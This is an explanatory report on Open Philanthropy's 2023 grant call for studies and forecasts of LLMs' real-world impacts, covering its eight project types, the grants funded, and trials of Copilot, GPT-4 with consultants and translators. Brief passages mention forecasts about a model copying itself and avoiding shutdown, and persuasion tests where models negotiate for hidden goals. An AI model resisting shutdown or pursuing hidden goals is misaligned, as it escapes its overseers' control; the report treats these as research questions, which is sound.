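# Open Philanthropy's 2023 Call for Studies and Forecasts of the Real-World Impacts of Language Models

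## What the call asked for and why

On 10 November 2023, the American grantmaker Open Philanthropy invited researchers to apply for grants to study the real-world effects of large language models (LLMs). An LLM is an AI model that learns from vast amounts of text to produce and work with language; OpenAI's GPT-4 was the strongest at the time. The call, *Studying and Forecasting the Real-World Impacts of Systems Built from LLMs*, lists eight kinds of project it might fund, from experiments on professionals at work to expert forecasts. Open Philanthropy launched this impacts call together with a benchmarks call, which sought new tests of how well AI systems do difficult real-world tasks. (A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, used to compare models.) The impacts call had closed by 3 May 2024, after about $2 million in grants.

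Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The organisation changed its name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. In the announcement, Coefficient Giving (2025) said it had given over $4 billion with the couple and had supported AI safety since 2015, seven years before ChatGPT. The funder had therefore worried about AI catastrophe long before the impacts call, and that concern shows in the questions its staff thought worth funding.

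### The disagreement of November 2023

Ajeya Cotra, who oversaw Open Philanthropy's grants for research to clarify the risks from AI, announced both calls in *Two New Requests for Proposals* (Cotra, 2023). She described a split among experts. Some predicted that AI systems would outperform human professionals at virtually all tasks within decades. Others thought people had overstated what LLMs could do, and expected a modest impact before the technology ran into fundamental limits.

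Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals*, the benchmarks call, gives a narrower range for the optimists, five to twenty years, and cites people on both sides in its footnotes. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other leading researchers had written that generalist AI might overtake human abilities in many critical domains "within this decade or the next". OpenAI thought it conceivable that AI would exceed expert skill in most domains within ten years. Yann LeCun, by contrast, held that a system trained only on language would never approximate human intelligence, and that the field would abandon the current kind of LLM within a few years. Andrew Ng put human-level AI 30 to 50 years away. Gary Marcus thought it at least 80% likely that reaching it would require a paradigm shift beyond deep learning alone.

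These people were answering different questions. LeCun, Ng and Marcus were talking about human-level intelligence, and someone could agree with them completely and still expect LLMs to disrupt call centres or software firms. A model might also match experts on tests but change little, because companies are slow to adopt it or the work involves things nobody wrote down. The impacts call was about this gap between what a model can do and what happens when people use it.

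Open Philanthropy's premise was that the right approach to policy and safety "depends crucially" on near-term impacts, and that experts disagreed about them. It explained its reasoning in a long footnote to the benchmarks call. If AI systems soon outperform people across the board, they could cause catastrophic harm, possibly human extinction, either on human instructions or because training leaves them with drives that nobody wanted. In that case, Open Philanthropy argued, controlling powerful LLMs should be an international priority on the level of stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, and even a global ban on frontier development could be justified. If the fears are science fiction, the same measures would be a huge overreach. If the truth lies somewhere in between, the details matter a great deal, because regulators could fit their rules to the particular abilities that cause problems.

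Staff described the split more bluntly in the slides for a webinar on 29 November 2023, *Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs*, writing that some people expected most remote jobs to be automated within a few years, while others thought LLMs were "a parlor trick". They noted that governments and companies were already basing many decisions on tests of what models can do, with little agreement on what to test or how.

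Much of the concern was about LLM agents. An LLM agent combines an LLM with a program that carries out the actions the model selects, for instance in a web browser, and feeds the results back to the model. This lets the system pursue an open-ended task over many steps. A chatbot can draft a short script, but a capable agent could also test it, look up the error messages and try again. Open Philanthropy similarly contrasted a chatbot that can offer advice on stealing someone's identity with an agent that could carry out all the steps itself. In late 2023 agents were very new and had been used little for either programming or crime.

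### Randomized trials

Randomized controlled trials come first in the list of eight. In these trials, researchers randomly assign people either to get access to an LLM product or to a comparison group. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may differ from people who don't, for example by being more skilled or more keen on new tools. Open Philanthropy wanted trials that measure how much LLM products raise human productivity on real-world tasks, and pointed applicants to two existing ones.

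One study, *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023), tested GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant that suggests lines and whole functions as the programmer types. The experiment ran in May and June 2022, before ChatGPT's release, when Copilot used an OpenAI model called Codex. The researchers hired 95 freelance programmers through the job site Upwork and assigned 45 to use Copilot and 50 to work without it. Both groups could search the web as usual. Each programmer had to write a simplified HTTP server, the software that answers a browser's request for a page, in JavaScript. The program had to read a request and return the right response, but it handled no real network traffic. A submission was complete once it passed twelve automatic checks. Pay ranged from $160 for finishing within half an hour down to $20 for taking more than two and a half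 hours.

Among those who finished, the Copilot group took 71 minutes on average and the comparison group 161, a reduction of 55.8%. Open Philanthropy cited the company's own earlier write-up, GitHub's *Research* (2022), and summarised the result as a cut from about two hours to about one, although the comparison group's average was closer to three. A slightly larger share of the Copilot group completed the task, 78% against 70%, but the sample was so small that this difference could easily be due to chance.

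The trial provided weaker evidence than its fame suggests. The 95% confidence interval for the time saved ran from 21% to 89%, so the data fit anything from a useful tool to a near-replacement for the programmer. Only 35 people in each group finished. Peng and colleagues tested one standard task with a clear end point and did not look at the quality of the code. Most of the authors worked for Microsoft or GitHub, which sells Copilot. Still, the trial measured time directly, which the opinion surveys of the day did not. Participants in both groups guessed that Copilot would make them about 35% more productive, well below the measured gain.

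The 2022 figure is best read as the effect of one early tool on one short, well-specified job, because later results vary. A larger field experiment at three organisations found roughly half that effect, according to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) lists randomized trials in which developers finished tasks 21% to 56% faster, and a more recent one in which experienced open-source developers were 19% slower with AI. The research organisation METR followed up on that slowdown with newer tools. METR (2026) estimated that tasks now took returning developers 18% less time and new recruits 4% less, but the intervals for both include no effect. It thinks AI from late 2025 probably did speed these developers up, perhaps by much more than the estimates, because the people and tasks that gain most from AI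 tended to drop out of the experiment. Studies also measure productivity in different ways. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, found 187 different markers of productivity across the literature, with a typical study using about five.

The other model trial studied management consultants instead of programmers. In 2023, researchers from Harvard Business School and elsewhere worked with the Boston Consulting Group to test GPT-4 with 758 of its consultants, about 7% of those in non-managerial roles. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland, Mollick and colleagues, 2026) is the journal version of the working paper that Open Philanthropy cited. The researchers preregistered the experiment. They publicly recorded its design and main measures before they knew the results, which makes it harder to choose measures afterwards because they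 look good.

Each consultant first did a task without AI as a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned each of them to one of three conditions: no AI, GPT-4, or GPT-4 with a short introduction to writing prompts. About half of the consultants did 18 tasks on inventing and launching a new product. The rest worked on a business case that required reconciling a spreadsheet with interviews of customers and company staff. Professionals at the firm designed both sets to resemble ordinary work there, and the firm uses some versions of the tasks to screen job applicants.

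On the product tasks, the consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the work and were 25.1% quicker, with clearly better quality. The business case went the other way. The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) gives the shares of correct answers:

| Condition | Correct on the business case |
|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% |
| GPT-4 and an introduction to prompting | 60% |

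GPT-4 had processed the numbers properly but missed a clue in the interviews, and many consultants accepted its wrong conclusion. The introduction to prompting seems, if anything, to have made their answers less accurate. More worryingly, the tables of Dell'Acqua and colleagues show that the AI users' answers to this case scored higher for coherence than the comparison group's, about 7 out of 10 against just under 6, although fewer of them were right. A manager skimming the answers might well have preferred the wrong ones.

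Open Philanthropy fairly summarised the trial as finding better and faster work on many tasks and lower quality on some, but the lower quality was on a single task, which the researchers had chosen because it was beyond GPT-4's abilities. The trial shows that AI can make skilled people worse at work they know well. It doesn't measure how often that happens in a normal week, because the researchers set the mix of tasks themselves, and that frequency is most of what a forecaster of real-world impact needs to know. The trial also tested only one model in mid-2023, and the tasks that AI helps or harms change with each new model.

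### Polls, interviews and collected cases

Open Philanthropy's second idea was to poll the public on whether they use LLM products, how much, for which tasks, and whether they find them useful. A trial can show what happens when workers are given an AI model, but not how many workers already use one or for what. The business site Business.com and the workplace network Fishbowl had run informal surveys, but Open Philanthropy had not seen a rigorous poll with random sampling. If a website asks its visitors about ChatGPT, the people most excited about it are more likely to answer, so the survey overestimates the share of users. Random sampling gives everyone in the population a known chance of selection, so the results also reflect people who would never have volunteered.

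Open Philanthropy also wanted some of these surveys to include longer interviews about where the products help and where they don't. It singled out one use, automating software development and AI research. This fits a worry behind its benchmarks call, where one of the three extreme capabilities it hoped to detect early was AI that hugely speeds up research and development, above all research on AI itself.

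The call next suggested in-depth interviews with people who deploy LLM agents. Possible interviewees included product teams at AI companies, firms that help others fit AI into their work, venture capitalists who invest in AI, and companies that use it. Open Philanthropy named no existing study as an example, but thought these people "should contain a wealth of knowledge" about uses, benefits and limits. They probably did, but most also had a commercial reason to promote AI, so an interviewer would need to counter that bias, for example by asking about projects that failed.

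The fourth idea was to gather cases of LLM use "in the wild". Researchers might collect posts from Reddit's ChatGPT forum, invite people to submit cases to a database, or partner with a company whose customers agreed to share theirs. Many individual stories were online, but Open Philanthropy knew of no one who had collected and analysed them. The staff dropped their insistence on random sampling for this idea. They accepted that the collection would not be representative, but thought it worth having because thousands of attempts to use LLMs in real jobs might reveal patterns in what the models do well and badly. That seems right, as long as nobody uses the collection to estimate percentages for the whole workforce.

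### Numbers, games, forecasts and overviews

Some of the evidence already existed but was scattered. For the fifth project type, Open Philanthropy wanted someone to estimate key numbers and collect them in one place. Its examples were HELM, which scores many language models on many benchmarks, the reference site Papers with Code, and the research group Epoch, which tracks things like hardware prices and spending on large training runs. The numbers missing from these sources were mostly economic. Open Philanthropy asked for the revenues and user numbers of LLM products, the valuations of companies with a stake in them, and spending along the supply chain, including chips and data centres. It also wanted the results of agent benchmarks collected in one place.

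The call also asked for broader indicators that might show AI's effects on the whole economy, or people's anticipation of those effects, such as real interest rates (interest rates adjusted for inflation). If investors expect AI to make them much richer soon, they have less reason to save today and more reason to borrow, so real rates should rise before AI has changed output. This indicator is attractive because it would reflect what people with money at risk believe. But government borrowing and central banks also move real rates, so a rise would be hard to attribute to AI.

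Unlike the others, the sixth type aims to improve the public's understanding as much as to collect data. Open Philanthropy invited interactive experiences in which people guess what LLMs can do and immediately find out whether they were right. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist, had built a game in which players predict whether GPT-4 will succeed at a task. Cameron Jones had a Turing test game, where players try to tell an AI from a human, and Joel Eriksson's Parrot Chess let people play chess against a language model. A variant would show how models improve with scale, as in the side-by-side demonstrations by the groups Sage and FAR AI. Researchers could also study records of players' interactions, though these would cover only the kind of people who play such games.

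The call lists expert forecasts seventh. Its two examples are a 2022 survey of AI researchers by AI Impacts and the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which the Forecasting Research Institute had experts and experienced forecasters debate catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy said it was "especially interested" in conditional forecasts, which give the probability of one event assuming that another has happened. Here, they would forecast a real-world impact or risk assuming a certain score on a benchmark.

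The footnotes of the benchmarks call give the reason for this preference. Concerned and sceptical participants in the tournament gave the same forecasts for MATH and MMLU, two popular exams for language models, so the actual scores could not show which camp had the better picture of the world. A follow-up project, the AI Adversarial Collaboration, found that the camps disagreed about whether an evaluation group would conclude by 2030 that a leading model could devise ways to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown outside the laboratory. The median forecast was 28.3% among the concerned and 1% among the sceptics, and the sceptics' forecasts implied that they would become more concerned if the group reached that conclusion.

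This is a neat way to make a disagreement testable, because both sides say in advance what a result would mean to them. Open Philanthropy called the evidence preliminary, and the method could fail in an obvious way. People who promised to change their minds may decide, once they see the result, that the test was a bad one. Even then, they would have to explain why they were departing from their own forecast.

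The last project type would combine benchmark results, commercial uses, case studies, market projections and expert surveys into an overall judgment about what LLM systems could do and would soon be able to do. Overviews of AI already existed, such as the AI 100 report and those of the consultancy McKinsey, and magazines like *TIME* ran occasional articles. Open Philanthropy wanted a frequently updated overview of LLM systems alone. As an example of a piece that reaches a definite answer, it cited an article in *Asterisk* magazine by the forecaster Jonathan Mann about when LLMs might make software developers obsolete. The title, *AI Isn’t Coming for Tech Jobs — Yet*, gives his answer. Frequent updates mattered because a judgment like Mann's can soon be out of date when the models change several times a year.

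### The junior partner of the benchmarks call

Open Philanthropy openly treated the impacts call as secondary to its benchmarks call, and encouraged anyone whose idea suited the benchmarks call to apply there. The impacts call covered a much broader range of fields and methods, and the staff expected its proposals to vary more in how well they served the funder's priorities. They warned applicants that they were more likely to reject proposals from this call and might take longer to investigate those they did fund. The webinar had several slides of criteria and examples for the benchmarks call and one slide, headed "RFP 2: Everything else", for the impacts call.

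The slides also explain that staff chose this order because they wanted to measure how well LLMs pursue goals by themselves, "not just acting as tools for humans". They expected autonomous agents to be influential, thought most AI catastrophe scenarios depended on this ability, and believed evaluators were neglecting it. Both example trials in the impacts call measured LLMs as tools for humans. A finding that a consultant works 25% faster with GPT-4 is good evidence about the economy over the next year or two, but only indirect evidence about what an agent could do alone. Much of the impacts call therefore addressed the part of the problem that staff ranked lower. The final funding also fit this ranking, with $25 million in grants from the benchmarks call.

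The calls still depended on each other. A forecast conditional on a benchmark score needs a benchmark that people take seriously, and the benchmarks call required tasks from real professions, at least some of which would take a human expert hours. Researchers could then use surveys and trials to check whether high scores on such a benchmark went along with any change in how people work.

As for what fell outside, the impacts call has no list of exclusions. The benchmarks call does, and it rules out broader studies of impact by name, including trials like those of Copilot and the consultants; these were exactly what the impacts call was for. The webinar slides add three exclusions that held for both calls:

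- projects to build more capable agents or tools
- tests of misalignment (an AI system pursuing aims its developers did not intend) or of jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules
- most toy settings, although applicants could argue that a simulation was close enough to reality

Academics, nonprofits and independent researchers could all apply, and there was no deadline. Grants could cover the cost of running the models. Companies could get money for a specific research project, but Open Philanthropy warned that the legal work might slow the process.

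The two calls began as a single four-page description from late July and early August 2023, which Cotra mentions in *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs* (2023), a post about whether measuring AI might also speed it up. Cotra drafted most of the impacts call in collaboration with Isabel Juniewicz and Tom Davidson, and Javier Prieto contributed ideas and investigated potential grants. Helen Toner, Ezra Karger and Jonathan Mann are among those thanked in the acknowledgments for discussions that shaped the text. Mann's article was the call's example of a good synthesis. Karger was research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, whose tournament was one of the call's examples of good forecasting.

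## Which projects were paid for, and whether the work sped AI up

The grant records of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures list seven grants that belong to the impacts call, or very probably do. They total $1,836,744, less than the $2 million Open Philanthropy reported when it closed the call on 3 May 2024.

| Recipient | Project and method | Amount | Award date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | Expert panel: repeated forecasts over two years | $1,071,000 | About October 2024 |
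| Carnegie Mellon University | Database and taxonomy of LLM use cases | $266,805 | May 2024 |
| University of California, Santa Barbara | Second grant for the same kind of database | $133,402 | No date found |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Red-line evaluations: defining and forecasting dangerous abilities | $125,000 | About March or April 2024 |
| Rethink Priorities | Surveys and interviews on LLM use | $115,887 | April 2024 |
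| Jennifer Lin | Written report on whether LLMs can plan | $70,000 | No date found |
| Ali Merali | Randomized controlled trials | $54,650 | July 2024 |

The approximate dates come from the order of entries in the lists. Open Philanthropy listed the red-line project among awards from spring 2024, and Good Ventures' *Grants Database* lists the panel right after a series of October awards.

Most of the traceable money went to forecasting, with $1,196,000 (65%) going to the Forecasting Research Institute's two projects. The use-case databases got 22%, Rethink Priorities' surveys and interviews 6%, Lin's report 4% and Merali's trials 3%. Randomized trials were first on the call's list of ideas, but the only trial project on record got the smallest of the seven grants.

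Open Philanthropy's staff may still have been interested in trials. A panel that questions many experts repeatedly for two years needs staff throughout, while a single researcher can run a trial on a modest budget. Perhaps few good proposals for trials came in. Still, the grants were small by the funder's own standard. The slides for *Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs* advertised a range of $0.3 million to $3 million, and only the panel's grant reached it. A single grant for biology benchmarks, to the research organisation FutureHouse, was $2,946,250, more than the grants from the whole impacts call combined.

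### Which grants belong to the call

Open Philanthropy names the request for proposals in its descriptions of five of the seven grants. *Carnegie Mellon University — LLM Use Case Database* describes the grant for Hong Shen and Fei Fang's project as one of two for the work, and the other went to William Wang's team at Santa Barbara. Carnegie Mellon's grant is twice Santa Barbara's, to within a dollar, so the two look like shares of a single budget of about $400,000. The other three of the five grants funded surveys led by David Moss at Rethink Priorities, Lin's report and Merali's trials.

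Open Philanthropy attributed the red-line grant to a "funding stream" on the real-world impacts of LLM systems, without mentioning a request for proposals. The project was to last three months. The institute later received $358,850 for a follow-up on "tripwire" capabilities, which Open Philanthropy listed separately.

The panel is by far the largest of the seven grants, and its link to the impacts call is the least certain. Open Philanthropy's description of the grant does not mention either call. But the note that closed the impacts call listed "a forthcoming experts panel forecasting the capabilities and economic impacts of AI" among the projects funded, and this grant closely fits that description. The other six grants total only $765,744, so without the panel it would be hard to account for the rest of the $2 million.

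Merali's award dates from July 2024, according to Good Ventures' *Ali Merali — Economics Research on AI Model Scaling Effects*, and the panel's from about October, months after the call had closed. The closure probably stopped only new applications, and the paperwork for projects already under discussion took longer. The word "forthcoming" suggests this was the case for the panel. Rethink Priorities received its award in April, before the closure, according to Good Ventures' *Rethink Priorities — Research on LLM Use*.

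The remaining $163,256 may just be rounding, since someone could reasonably describe $1.84 million as "$2 million". If a grant is missing from the total, a good candidate is the $174,112 that Open Philanthropy gave to the Institute for Replication for "Large Language Model Replication Games". The institute organises events where researchers try to reproduce published findings, and Open Philanthropy listed the grant close to other awards from March 2024. Adding it would bring the total to $2,010,856, but a close match to a rounded figure is weak evidence that it belongs. If it does, forecasting's share falls to 59%, and if the games also assigned people at random to work with or without a model, the share for trials rises from 3% to about 11%.

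Three other grants from the period could have come from the impacts call, but they probably came from elsewhere in the AI budget. None of their descriptions mentions either call, and adding even the smallest would bring the total to $2.3 million. Open Philanthropy gave Sage $550,000 for public explainers and demonstrations of what AI can do, which is very close to the interactive experiences the call had requested. The other two grants funded university research on how persuasive LLMs are. Good Ventures' *University of California, San Diego — AI Persuasiveness Evaluation* records $470,731 for tests in which models try to change people's minds or negotiate for hidden goals, and Open Philanthropy gave Yale $596,200 over two years for a similar evaluation. Open Philanthropy attributed a fourth grant, $532,400 for tournaments on the forecasting site Metaculus comparing human forecasters with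 LLMs, to the benchmarks call.

Of the eight project types in the impacts call, three have no traceable grant at all:

- in-depth interviews with people who deploy LLM agents
- collections of key numbers about the AI industry and the economy
- interactive games and demonstrations, unless Sage's grant counts

The grants only partly covered the frequently updated overview of LLM abilities. Lin's report pulled together existing evidence, but on one ability and at one point in time. Rethink Priorities' grant included interviews, but they covered how various groups use and see LLMs in their work and daily lives. The lack of interviews with deployers is probably the most regrettable gap, because staff had said they most wanted to understand autonomous agents, and those interviews were the only project type devoted to agents in commercial use.

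### Lin's report on planning

Open Philanthropy paid Jennifer Lin $70,000 for a public report on whether LLMs can do model-based planning. Lin had worked in theoretical physics and then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and later moved to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks. Lin had reviewed Cotra's well-known forecast of when transformative AI might arrive, and the review won a prize in a contest for criticism of effective altruism, the movement closest to Open Philanthropy.

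In AI research, a system that does model-based planning usually represents the current state of the world, predicts how actions would change it, and uses those predictions to compare sequences of actions before taking the first one. A chess player is planning in this sense when she thinks through what would happen if she took the bishop, but not when she moves a knight out of habit because the position resembles many others, even if the move is just as good.

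The system has a function f that takes a state s and an action a and returns the predicted next state, f(s, a). It applies f repeatedly to find a sequence of actions that leads to a desirable state. With ten options at every step, there are a million six-step plans and ten billion ten-step plans, so a practical planner has to be efficient, discarding most plans without working them through.

The question was central to the dispute behind the impacts call. An LLM learns by predicting text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If it learns only what plans tend to look like, it should do well on familiar problems and fail on unfamiliar ones with many dependent steps. The sceptics would then be right to expect LLMs to be useful for drafting but poor at managing projects. If training also teaches it to simulate consequences, larger models should be able to do long and unfamiliar jobs.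 People on both sides often appealed to "world models", but Lin noticed that they meant different things by the term. The report therefore starts with a definition of planning that researchers could, in principle, compare with the processing inside a trained network.

Lin posted the report, which runs to about 40 pages, with a summary on a forum for AI safety research, and warned that it was still rough and that a few concepts, including efficient planning, lacked complete definitions. It relies mainly on results from existing benchmarks. Lin concluded that LLMs up to GPT-4 probably could not do model-based planning over more than a trivial number of steps, even when the states were very simple. More tentatively, Lin concluded that o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before answering, seemed to have a similar limit when the states were somewhat more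 complex but still relatively simple.

Lin's explanation for the limit was that a model that reasons in text has to write down each intermediate state, which it can only do if the state fits into a compact string of tokens. A chessboard fits easily, but the state of a building site or of a negotiation among five people doesn't. Lin thought that larger models of the same kind might be able to plan, though inefficiently, by writing everything out, and left open whether they could ever plan efficiently. It was also unclear whether important real-world tasks require efficient planning.

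A separate 2024 study, *On The Planning Abilities of OpenAI’s O1 Models*, had similar results. In its tests, o1-preview beat GPT-4 and followed constraints better, but its plans often contained redundant steps and it generalised poorly in spatially complex tasks.

Benchmark results are hard to interpret as evidence about cognition, because a model can fail a puzzle by misreading the rules or pass because it saw the solution in training. Lin acknowledged that the existing tests measured planning imperfectly, and suggested a new one. Some evidence also comes from inside networks. In the summer of 2024, Lin worked on Othello-GPT, a small network that learns to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, and found signs that it computes the state of the board. That would be only the first of the three ingredients of planning.

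The verdicts on GPT-4 and o1 are out of date because much stronger models have replaced both. Researchers have also got around part of the problem by having the LLM write a planner, an ordinary program that does the searching. One reader of Lin's post asked whether people can plan in this sense in their heads, or whether they too depend on writing out the intermediate steps. This matters to forecasters because economic impact depends on whether an agent can do the job, and one that plans badly unaided but well with written notes and a search program still can. Lin's question about efficiency remains relevant because efficiency affects how much such an agent would cost to run.

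### Would measuring AI speed it up?

A careful account of what stops LLMs from planning helps forecasters, but it also helps engineers who want to remove the obstacle. People who worry about AI catastrophe had long complained that research measuring AI can speed up its development in this way. Before launching the calls, Cotra wrote that she expected the work to bring superhuman AI closer. She thought this could happen mainly if measurements revealed commercial uses and attracted investment, or if good tests helped researchers improve their designs and training methods faster.

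She thought the benefits were larger. If superhuman AI was close, good measurements would convince people of it and make it possible to tie precautions to what models can actually do. But she was also wary of the unilateralist's curse. If thirty funders can each launch a risky project alone, and each makes an honest but imperfect guess about whether it would do good, the project goes ahead even if only one of them is optimistic enough. The decision then rests with whoever overestimates the project's value the most. One remedy is for funders to consult each other before going ahead.

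Cotra therefore sent a survey to 47 relatively senior people who had worked full-time on reducing existential risk from AI for several years, with a deadline of 8 September 2023. She tried to cover the main camps, including academics, policy researchers, and staff at AI companies and at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its pessimism. Thirty of the 47 people answered.

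Respondents could first give their gut reaction. Sixteen liked the idea and 11 felt torn. They then rated how independent their views on the topic were, on a scale from 1 to 5, and 25 of them chose 4 or 5. The main question was whether the draft call would do more good than harm, all things considered, leaving aside what else Cotra could do with her time:

| Overall view | Respondents |
|---|---|
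| Positive | 11 |
| Lean positive | 14 |
| No idea | 4 |
| Lean negative | 1 |
| Negative | 0 |

This is strong evidence that Cotra was not out of step with her colleagues. Even if all 17 people who didn't reply had been opposed, supporters would still have outnumbered opponents by 25 to 18. It is weaker evidence that the colleagues were right. Cotra chose the recipients, and those who let her name them included Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, and her husband, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. But this community worries about acceleration more than almost anyone else, so its approval is still some evidence.

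The written comments are more informative than the totals. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who answered "no idea", feared that evaluations would create a false sense of security, and saw no workable plan for what to do once they revealed a dangerous ability. Oliver Habryka leaned positive but thought it depended on how the money was spent. He thought spending $5 million to train frontier models on many game environments would be bad, but spending less than about $1 million to adapt existing models was probably fine. Jonathan Uesato was also positive, but more confident about tests for dangerous abilities than about measuring real-world abilities in general, partly because tests for dangerous abilities are less useful for advancing AI.

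At the November 2023 webinar, staff gave much the same answer as Cotra. According to the slides, keeping some benchmarks private can reduce the risk, and for most benchmarks the gains from consensus and better governance outweigh the acceleration. The presenter labelled this a personal view.

### The complaint of July 2024

Criticism became more specific once the grants were public. In *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants*, posted on 12 July 2024, the pseudonymous Effective Altruism Forum member defun (2024) objected to two awards from the benchmarks call. Princeton had received $1,045,620 for a software engineering benchmark under Karthik Narasimhan, who described his goal as building intelligent agents. Carnegie Mellon had received $547,452 for a benchmark of web-based office tasks under Graham Neubig, who was also a co-founder of All Hands AI, a company developing an open-source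 programming agent called OpenDevin.

The rules of both calls excluded projects to build more capable agents, so this looked like a contradiction. defun noted that Open Philanthropy had anticipated the problem. Max Nadeau had explained at the webinar that researchers often need to build a good agent to show what a model can do, but that staff expected "the majority of the effort" to go into measurement. If researchers test a strong model with a clumsy program around it, they will underestimate what it can do, and the results will be falsely reassuring. A good evaluation of agents therefore always involves some agent building, and the exclusion can only limit how much.

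The replies were mixed. The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt argued that it can make sense to fund the useful part of someone's work even if another part is harmful, particularly for benchmarks, because it is easy to check whether the person delivered them. He thought "advancing capabilities" was too crude a category because it includes some of the most valuable work and some of the most harmful. He conceded that a new benchmark might give developers a target, but thought they would probably have found a similar one anyway. He was still mildly sceptical of the grants, mainly because he suspected the benchmarks would be underwhelming. Another commenter thought the money for Neubig directly supported OpenDevin and asked for more transparency.

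The complaint shows that both recipients built agents, but not that the grants paid for that work. A grant can still free up other money, and a professor who learns how agents fail on office tasks will probably use that knowledge when designing the next one. The two awards make up about 6% of the $25 million that Open Philanthropy reported when it closed the benchmarks call two weeks later. That call also had a benefit, as Coefficient Giving later reported that developers or testers had used several of the resulting benchmarks to examine frontier models before release.

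### How far the objection applies to the seven grants

The 2024 complaint doesn't apply to the impacts call. None of the seven grants was for building an agent or training a model, and all but the panel grant are well below Habryka's rough limit of $1 million. The panel grant is slightly above it, but it pays for people's forecasts.

The worry about investment is harder to dismiss. Open Philanthropy funded Merali to estimate how much a model's scale affects people's performance on economically relevant tasks, which an AI company would want to know when deciding whether to pay for a larger training run. A taxonomy of what people use LLMs for could also serve as a list of product ideas, and surveys of users resemble market research. Together these projects received $570,744, or 31% of the traceable money, and they fit the first of Cotra's two mechanisms quite well. Lin's report fits the second,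 since it identifies a possible bottleneck and proposes a benchmark for it.

The work probably sped AI up very little. AI companies can see how their own customers use their products and can run their own trials, so public research mostly helps everyone else catch up. OpenAI had already released o1 by the time Lin wrote about its planning, and would have known without the report that planning mattered. Disappointing published results can also discourage investment, as a finding that larger models barely help professionals might have done.

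Soares's objection applies more to this list than the objection about acceleration does. A forecast or a trial can be accurate, cheap and harmless and still achieve nothing if the people who write policy or set safety rules would have done the same without it.

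## Randomized trials of professionals working with thirteen models

Trials like those of Copilot and the Boston consultants compare people who have an AI model with people who don't. Their results go out of date quickly because the next model may help more, and the data can't be used to estimate how much more. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024) used a design meant to stay informative for longer. Merali, an economist at Yale University, randomly assigned workers to one of thirteen models of different sizes, or to no model, and measured how their results changed with model size.

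The idea comes from machine learning. Researchers had found that a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls in a regular way as developers increase its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. They call such a relation a scaling law. Merali looked for one with a worker's time, grade or pay in place of the loss. In its simplest form, the law is a straight line:

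time = a + b × log₁₀(training compute)

A tenfold increase in compute adds one to the logarithm, so b is the number of seconds that a model with ten times the compute adds or (if b is negative) saves. Forecasters can often guess how much compute the models of 2028 will use but not how good they will be. If the line continues, they can estimate how good the models will be from how much compute they will use.

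The experiment assigned models to workers at random, but it didn't randomize how much compute each model had. The larger models also tended to be newer, and they came from companies with different data and methods, so the slope reflects those differences as well as compute. Adding participants can't fix this, because the experiment would still have only thirteen data points on the effect of compute.

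### The translators

Merali recruited 300 professional translators through the freelancing sites Freelancer and Fiverr, 100 each for Spanish, Hindi and Arabic. All had at least a year of experience, and over 70% had three years or more. Each translated a short English text without any AI or software, as a baseline, and then five more texts, either alone or with the assigned model. This made 1,800 tasks in total, 1,500 of them in the main experiment.

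The texts were single paragraphs of about 70 to 115 words. They included an abstract about drug prices, a politician's question about the supply of straw, and a passage of fiction. On average, the translators rated the texts' similarity to their ordinary work at 3.5 out of 5. Everyone who finished got $10, plus $2 for each translation that scored at least 6 out of 7. Each score was the average of grades from three experienced translators, who could earn a bonus if their grades were close to the other graders'.

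Translations took an average of 600.7 seconds without AI and 413.8 seconds with any of the models, a reduction of 31.1%. The comparison group was small, at about 108 tasks or 22 people, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 15% to 48%. Grades rose only slightly, from 4.51 to 4.71, and the difference is statistically significant only after adjusting for the language and the text.

Larger models helped translators more. For each tenfold increase in training compute, translators worked 12.3% faster, their grades rose by a quarter of a point (0.18 standard deviations), and they earned 16.1% more per minute. Merali's fitted line for grades crosses the average for unaided translators at about 10²⁴ operations of training compute, so the smallest models may have made the translations slightly worse.

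Merali also gives these figures per "GPT-jump", the roughly 70-fold increase in compute from one numbered GPT model to the next. Since log₁₀(70) is 1.845, a jump is 1.845 tenfold increases. If each tenfold increase saves 12.3% of the original time, a jump saves 1.845 × 12.3% = 22.7%, which is Merali's figure. If each saves 12.3% of the time that remained before it, a jump leaves 0.877^1.845 = 78.5% and saves 21.5%.

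The two versions barely differ over one jump but diverge after that. The 12.3% is a saving of 51 seconds divided by the average time with AI. If every tenfold increase saved another 51 seconds, the translator would need no time after about eight of them. Compounding the savings avoids this, and Merali's tables include a regression that does so, with the logarithm of time as the outcome. It gives a smaller effect, about 9% per tenfold increase and 16% per jump. The difference between the regressions suggests that much of the saving came from translations that would otherwise have taken very long. The 9% figure is safer for extrapolating to much larger models.

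The evidence that larger models help translators is good, though less precise than Merali's statistics suggest. The published standard errors for the comparison with unaided work match what an ordinary regression would give for 1,500 unrelated tasks. But five translations by one person resemble each other, and a model's quirks affect everyone who uses it, so the real uncertainty is larger. The result for grades would survive a considerable correction, but the result for earnings might not. Merali gives the p-value for earnings (the probability of so large an effect by chance alone) as 0.001, but the coefficient and standard error in the table imply about 0.01.

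### Did weaker translators gain four times as much?

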